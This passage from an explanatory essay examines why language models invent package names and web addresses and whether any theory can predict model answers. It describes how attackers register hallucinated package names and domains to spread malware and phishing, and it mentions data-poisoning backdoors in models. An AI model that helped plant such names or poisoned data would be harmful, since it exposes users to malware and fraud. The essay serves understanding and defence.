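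To test whether these errors were random, the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and reran each one ten times. The same name came back every time for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. Many of these errors therefore recur as reliably as a planted falsehood would, though nobody is known to have planted them.

Spracklen and colleagues also looked for ordinary sources of the invented package names. They expected many of the names to belong to packages deleted since the models were trained. They found 12,871 deleted packages, but only 133 of these matched any of the 76,489 invented Python names they examined. Another 8.7% of the invented names belonged to real JavaScript packages, so the models had probably learned a real name and used it for the wrong language. Only 13.4% differed from a real Python package's name by two characters or fewer. The researchers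 say the underlying cause is still an open question.

One of the 16 models produced 81% of the invented names, so a few bad documents in widely shared training text are unlikely to have caused most of them.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeats the experiment with five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names, about the same as commercial models in 2024. All five models invented the same 104 names. Churilov suggests that some of these come from tutorials that call a package by an informal name, and others from models extending a real naming pattern too far. For example, "@ember/service" is part of a larger package, Ember, but nobody can install it separately. Churilov did not search training data to test these suggestions.

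Some outputs reported as errors are correct, so anyone trying to explain a false output should first check that it is false. An earlier version of Churilov's list included 26 names that were not errors. In Python, the name used to import a package can differ from the package's own name, and the models had used the right one.

If a model repeatedly recommends a software package that doesn't exist, an attacker can register the name and upload malicious code. Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, tested this in 2024. According to Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, models kept recommending "huggingface-cli", although the correct name is "huggingface[cli]". Lanyado published an empty package under the wrong name, and it received 30,000 downloads in three months. That figure doesn't measure how many people followed a model's advice, because automated systems also download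 new packages.

Attackers do not seem to register these names often. Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 invented names had been registered about six months later, and at least one of those packages had contained malware. His list of shared names had been public by mistake for most of that time, so he could check whether publication attracted attackers. Someone had registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, or about 1% of each. The comparison is too small to rule out a modest effect.

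Attackers have done the same with web addresses. Business Standard reported in July 2026 that Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had found several models giving the same non-existent address for a marketplace run by a national postal service. Attackers registered the address 23 days later and built a copy of the postal service's website that collected visitors' card details and identity documents.

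The models produced the address before the fake website existed, so they could not have learned it from that site. The attackers could have mentioned the address online beforehand, but the published account gives no sign of this. It is also uncertain whether the attackers got the address from a model, because a person could easily think of adding "marketplace" to the name of a postal service. In either case, an attacker can profit from a false answer without having planted it.

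Churilov also found at least 23 names that had belonged to malicious packages before he tested the models. The models still suggested these names after the registries had removed the malware. They may have learned the names from the registries or from security reports. Alternatively, the attackers may have picked names that people were likely to type by mistake, and the models may have made the same mistakes independently. The dates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

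### Which sources people manage to find

The successful investigations relied on evidence that is unavailable for most false answers. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is so rare that a few matching texts count as evidence, and OpenAI had named a public collection that probably contained the phrase. OpenAI could compare reward scores for outputs on the same task with and without the word "goblin". The times when Grok's remarks started and stopped were publicly visible. By contrast, DeepSeek-V3 gives Kalai's birthday as 3 July, which is a common date, and investigators outside the company cannot see its training set or internal records.

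A rare phrase is not enough on its own to trace an output to training data. An invented package name can be as distinctive as the microscopy phrase and is easy to search for, but if the model put the name together from familiar parts, no earlier document will contain it.

Published cases also make tracing look easier than it is, because people seldom publish investigations that found nothing. Suppose researchers investigated 1,000 strange outputs and found the source of 20. If they published 18 of the 20 successes and 10 of the 980 failures, the success rate among published cases would be 64%, though the real rate was 2%.

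Companies also choose which explanations to release. The goblins in OpenAI's model outputs were mostly harmless and even charming, so explaining them posed little risk to the company. xAI had a reason to prefer an explanation that blamed one person for breaking its rules over one that blamed its normal procedures. Most false answers are never explained at all, because an error such as a wrong birthday looks like any other date and few users would think to investigate it.

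## Whether a scientific theory of model behaviour exists

Researchers have theories that make accurate predictions about language models, although people who doubt that anyone can trace a false answer often say there is no scientific theory of why the models behave as they do. The predictions are mostly about averages and the course of training, and none of the theories predicts how a model will answer a question such as when Kalai was born.

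### What a theory would have to predict

A full theory would take a model's training data, its training procedure and a prompt, and give the probability of each answer before anyone trained or ran the model:

data + training procedure + prompt → probability of each answer

It would also predict how these probabilities would change if someone deleted a web page from the training data, rewarded the model for declining to answer, or reworded the question. Chance would limit its precision. Hu and colleagues got very different success rates for the same kind of backdoor when they repeated a training run, so even a good theory might have to predict a range.

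Developers already know the exact rules of training. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that someone running an experiment can inspect the network's design, the data, the loss and the rule for each training step. In its simplest form, the rule is

new parameters = old parameters − η × slope of the loss

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Anyone with DeepSeek's data, code, random numbers and hardware could follow the rules and find out what the model answers, but that would mean training the model again. Simon and colleagues think the main obstacle is complexity rather than hidden information, because huge numbers of parameters affect one another at every step. A useful theory would have to reach the answer with far less work.

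The standard in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) applies to models that have already been trained. Under this standard, researchers understand a network's decisions if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. One of the paper's examples is a small transformer that learned to add numbers the way people add hours on a clock, where 9 + 6 = 3. A person might add and then subtract 12, but the network used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves. Researchers understood this only after studying the trained network.

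### A precise forecast of the average loss

The best-known quantitative predictions about language models are scaling laws. Within a family of similar models, the average loss on new text falls along a smooth curve as developers add data, parameters or computing power. For data, the curve has the form

loss = a × (number of training tokens)^(−b)

Researchers estimate a and b from smaller training runs. For example, if b were 0.1 and a model trained on 1 trillion tokens had a loss of 2.50, the forecast loss for 10 trillion tokens would be 2.50 × 10^(−0.1), or about 1.99. Developers use forecasts of this kind to decide how to divide their computing budget.

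Now suppose that two models both reach the forecast loss on a billion tokens of test text, in which Kalai's birthday appears once, as a single token. One model gives the correct date a probability of 90%, so its loss on that token is −ln(0.9), or 0.105. The other guesses evenly among 365 dates, so its loss is −ln(1/365), or 5.900. The effect on the average loss is

(5.900 − 0.105) ÷ 1,000,000,000 ≈ 0.000000006

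The loss forecast would have to be accurate to about nine decimal places to show whether the model could give the correct birthday. Even then, a tiny improvement on other text could cancel the difference, and nobody could tell from the loss which wrong date the second model would give.

Researchers also have to measure the exponent b, because no framework yet reliably predicts it for realistic models, according to Simon and colleagues. Its value probably depends mostly on patterns in the data, but the network's design and the training algorithm may matter too. A scaling law is therefore a regularity that still needs an explanation, as Kepler's laws of planetary motion did before Newton.

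### Predictions about training and about classes of answers

Theorists have done better at explaining some other regularities, including one about curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the parameters move. If the loss is a simple bowl with curvature λ, each training step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of 150, the factor is −0.5, so the parameters overshoot the bottom but end up closer to it. With a curvature of 250, the factor is −1.5, and every step takes them further away. The parameters stop getting closer once the curvature reaches 2/η, which here is 200.

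In experiments with image classifiers that used the whole dataset for every training step, the largest curvature rose to about 2/η and stayed close to that value. The bowl example shows why 2/η is the boundary. More detailed mathematics explains why the curvature settles there, and its predictions closely match the measured path of the parameters. This theory succeeds in describing how the parameters move during training, but it doesn't explain what a model learns about any particular person.

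Other results come closer to answers. The singleton theorem gives a minimum error rate for a class of facts, and the theorem behind subliminal learning gives the direction of one small training step. For fine-tuning, there is also an approximation that can describe individual answers. A model gives each possible answer a score, which the software converts into a probability. If fine-tuning changes the parameters only slightly, then

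new score ≈ old score + (slope of the score) · (change in parameters)

Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning of language models behaves roughly this way. If an investigator calculated that some fine-tuning data would raise the score for 3 July by 0.7 more than the score for 4 July, the probability of 3 July relative to 4 July should roughly double, because e^0.7 is about 2. A theory of answers would need to make predictions of this kind, and some data attribution methods already rely on the same approximation.

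To use the approximation, however, an investigator has to measure the old scores and slopes in the actual model. The approximation doesn't explain how pretraining produced them. In the idealised case where it holds exactly throughout training, the network's internal representations barely change, so this case leaves out much of what a model learns during pretraining.

Mathematicians can also prove facts about the outputs of very small models. Sharkey and colleagues describe a proof that a single-layer transformer reaches a certain level of accuracy on an artificial task. Even with such a small model, the proof was very difficult, and they consider similar guarantees for large general-purpose systems far beyond current methods.

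### How much researchers say they understand

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that nobody knows precisely why a model chooses certain words or why it sometimes makes a mistake when it is usually accurate. He says this is because a model's mechanisms develop during training, under conditions that developers set, whereas developers write ordinary software directly. He compares the process to growing a plant.

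His claim leaves room for some theory. In a footnote, he compares models to snowflakes and economies, which people understand in principle but not in detail. Physicists can explain why snowflakes have six sides but can't predict the shape of the next one. For models, most of the detail may still be missing. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, of which 30 million would be at most 3%.

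Amodei would bet strongly that within five to ten years researchers will be able to reliably diagnose problems in advanced models, and his company, Anthropic, aims to detect most problems by 2027. Reliable diagnosis would not require a full theory, just as a doctor can find a tumour on a scan without knowing what caused it. Anthropic hopes to gain a commercial advantage from this research, so Amodei has a reason to stress both the size of the problem and the chance of solving it.

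The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review for policymakers that drew on more than 100 experts, also describes the inner workings of models as poorly understood. It adds that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. Computer Weekly quotes its conclusion that models' behaviour is "often difficult to predict, even for developers". This is good evidence of what experts believe, but the word "often" allows for the predictions that do work.

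Sharkey and colleagues give more specific reasons. Researchers who study model internals look for features but have no satisfactory formal definition of one. They also don't know whether models really store more concepts than they have neurons in the way current methods assume, or whether this is only a useful approximation. When researchers replaced some of GPT-4's internal activity with a reconstruction built from 16 million features, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. A theory based on those features would therefore have missed much of what GPT-4 had learned.

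Simon and colleagues make the most optimistic case. They expect a theory, which they call learning mechanics, that would use mathematics to predict important properties of training and of the finished network, much as physics predicts how objects move. Their case rests partly on the regularities described above. They also cite evidence that very different networks often develop similar internal representations, which suggests that a simple explanation may exist.

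They answer several objections. One is that decades of work have produced no theory, to which they reply that successful large networks are recent and easy to experiment on, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. Another is that theorists study networks far simpler than a chatbot, to which they reply that partial theories are already useful. For example, developers can find a good learning rate on a small model and use it for a much larger one if they scale the networks correctly. This saves money, but it concerns training settings, so it is weak evidence that theorists will be able to explain a model's answers.

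The disagreement is smaller than the paper's title suggests. The title is in the future tense, and Imbue (2026), the AI company where Simon works, acknowledges in an announcement with the same title that no unified framework yet predicts what trained networks will do. Simon and his colleagues say their theory should not try to describe everything, since a map as detailed as the world would be as big as the world and of little use. They expect the theory to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning without help from research on model internals. Whether a date is Kalai's birthday is a question about meaning, so even the theory they hope for might not explain why a model answered 3 July.

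### Finding causes without a theory

Nobody has a theory that predicts particular answers from training data. It may still be possible to find what caused an answer, because experiments can establish causes before anyone has a theory to explain them. In 1747, the naval surgeon James Lind gave different remedies to pairs of sailors with scurvy, and the two who received oranges and lemons recovered fastest. Nobody identified vitamin C until around 1930. Engineers also built steam engines, and could test which changes improved them, before there was a theory of thermodynamics.

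Researchers have found causes in language models in the same way. Hu and colleagues compared poisoned and clean models and could conclude that the poisoned documents were responsible for the attacker's command, without a theory of how the documents changed the parameters. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams tried to identify it. More than one succeeded, some using tools for studying model internals. The teams knew there was a flaw to find, which made their task easier than investigating an ordinary false answer.

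Without a theory, researchers can't easily tell whether a finding applies elsewhere. In the nineteenth century, the Royal Navy replaced lemons with West Indian limes, which seemed just as good because they were also sour. Their juice contained much less vitamin C, and scurvy returned on some polar expeditions. Similarly, when Miao and Kearns repeated some true examples late in training, hallucination fell in T5-Small but rose in two versions of GPT-2. A developer who had tested only T5-Small might have made a GPT-style model hallucinate more.

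Investigators therefore have to recheck each finding in every new model. The similar representations that Simon and colleagues describe could eventually reduce this work, since a mechanism found in one model might then be likely to exist in others. But how similar two networks appear depends on the measure researchers use, and nobody knows how widely the similarity holds. Sharkey and colleagues note that most research on model internals has covered only three model families, and they consider it an open question how far its findings apply to others.

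Rechecking takes little compute when it only means changing a prompt, but a lot when it means training a large model. The lack of a theory matters most in the second case. With a good theory, an investigator could predict what DeepSeek-V3 would have answered if a set of suspicious pages had been left out of its training data, without training a second model.

Even with a perfect theory, outsiders would need DeepSeek's training data to apply it. Without seeing that data, they could not determine whether someone had planted a false page in it. Sampling would also still involve chance. Even if the theory gave the right probability for every date, they could not explain why the software produced 3 July rather than 15 June in one attempt without a record of the random numbers it drew.
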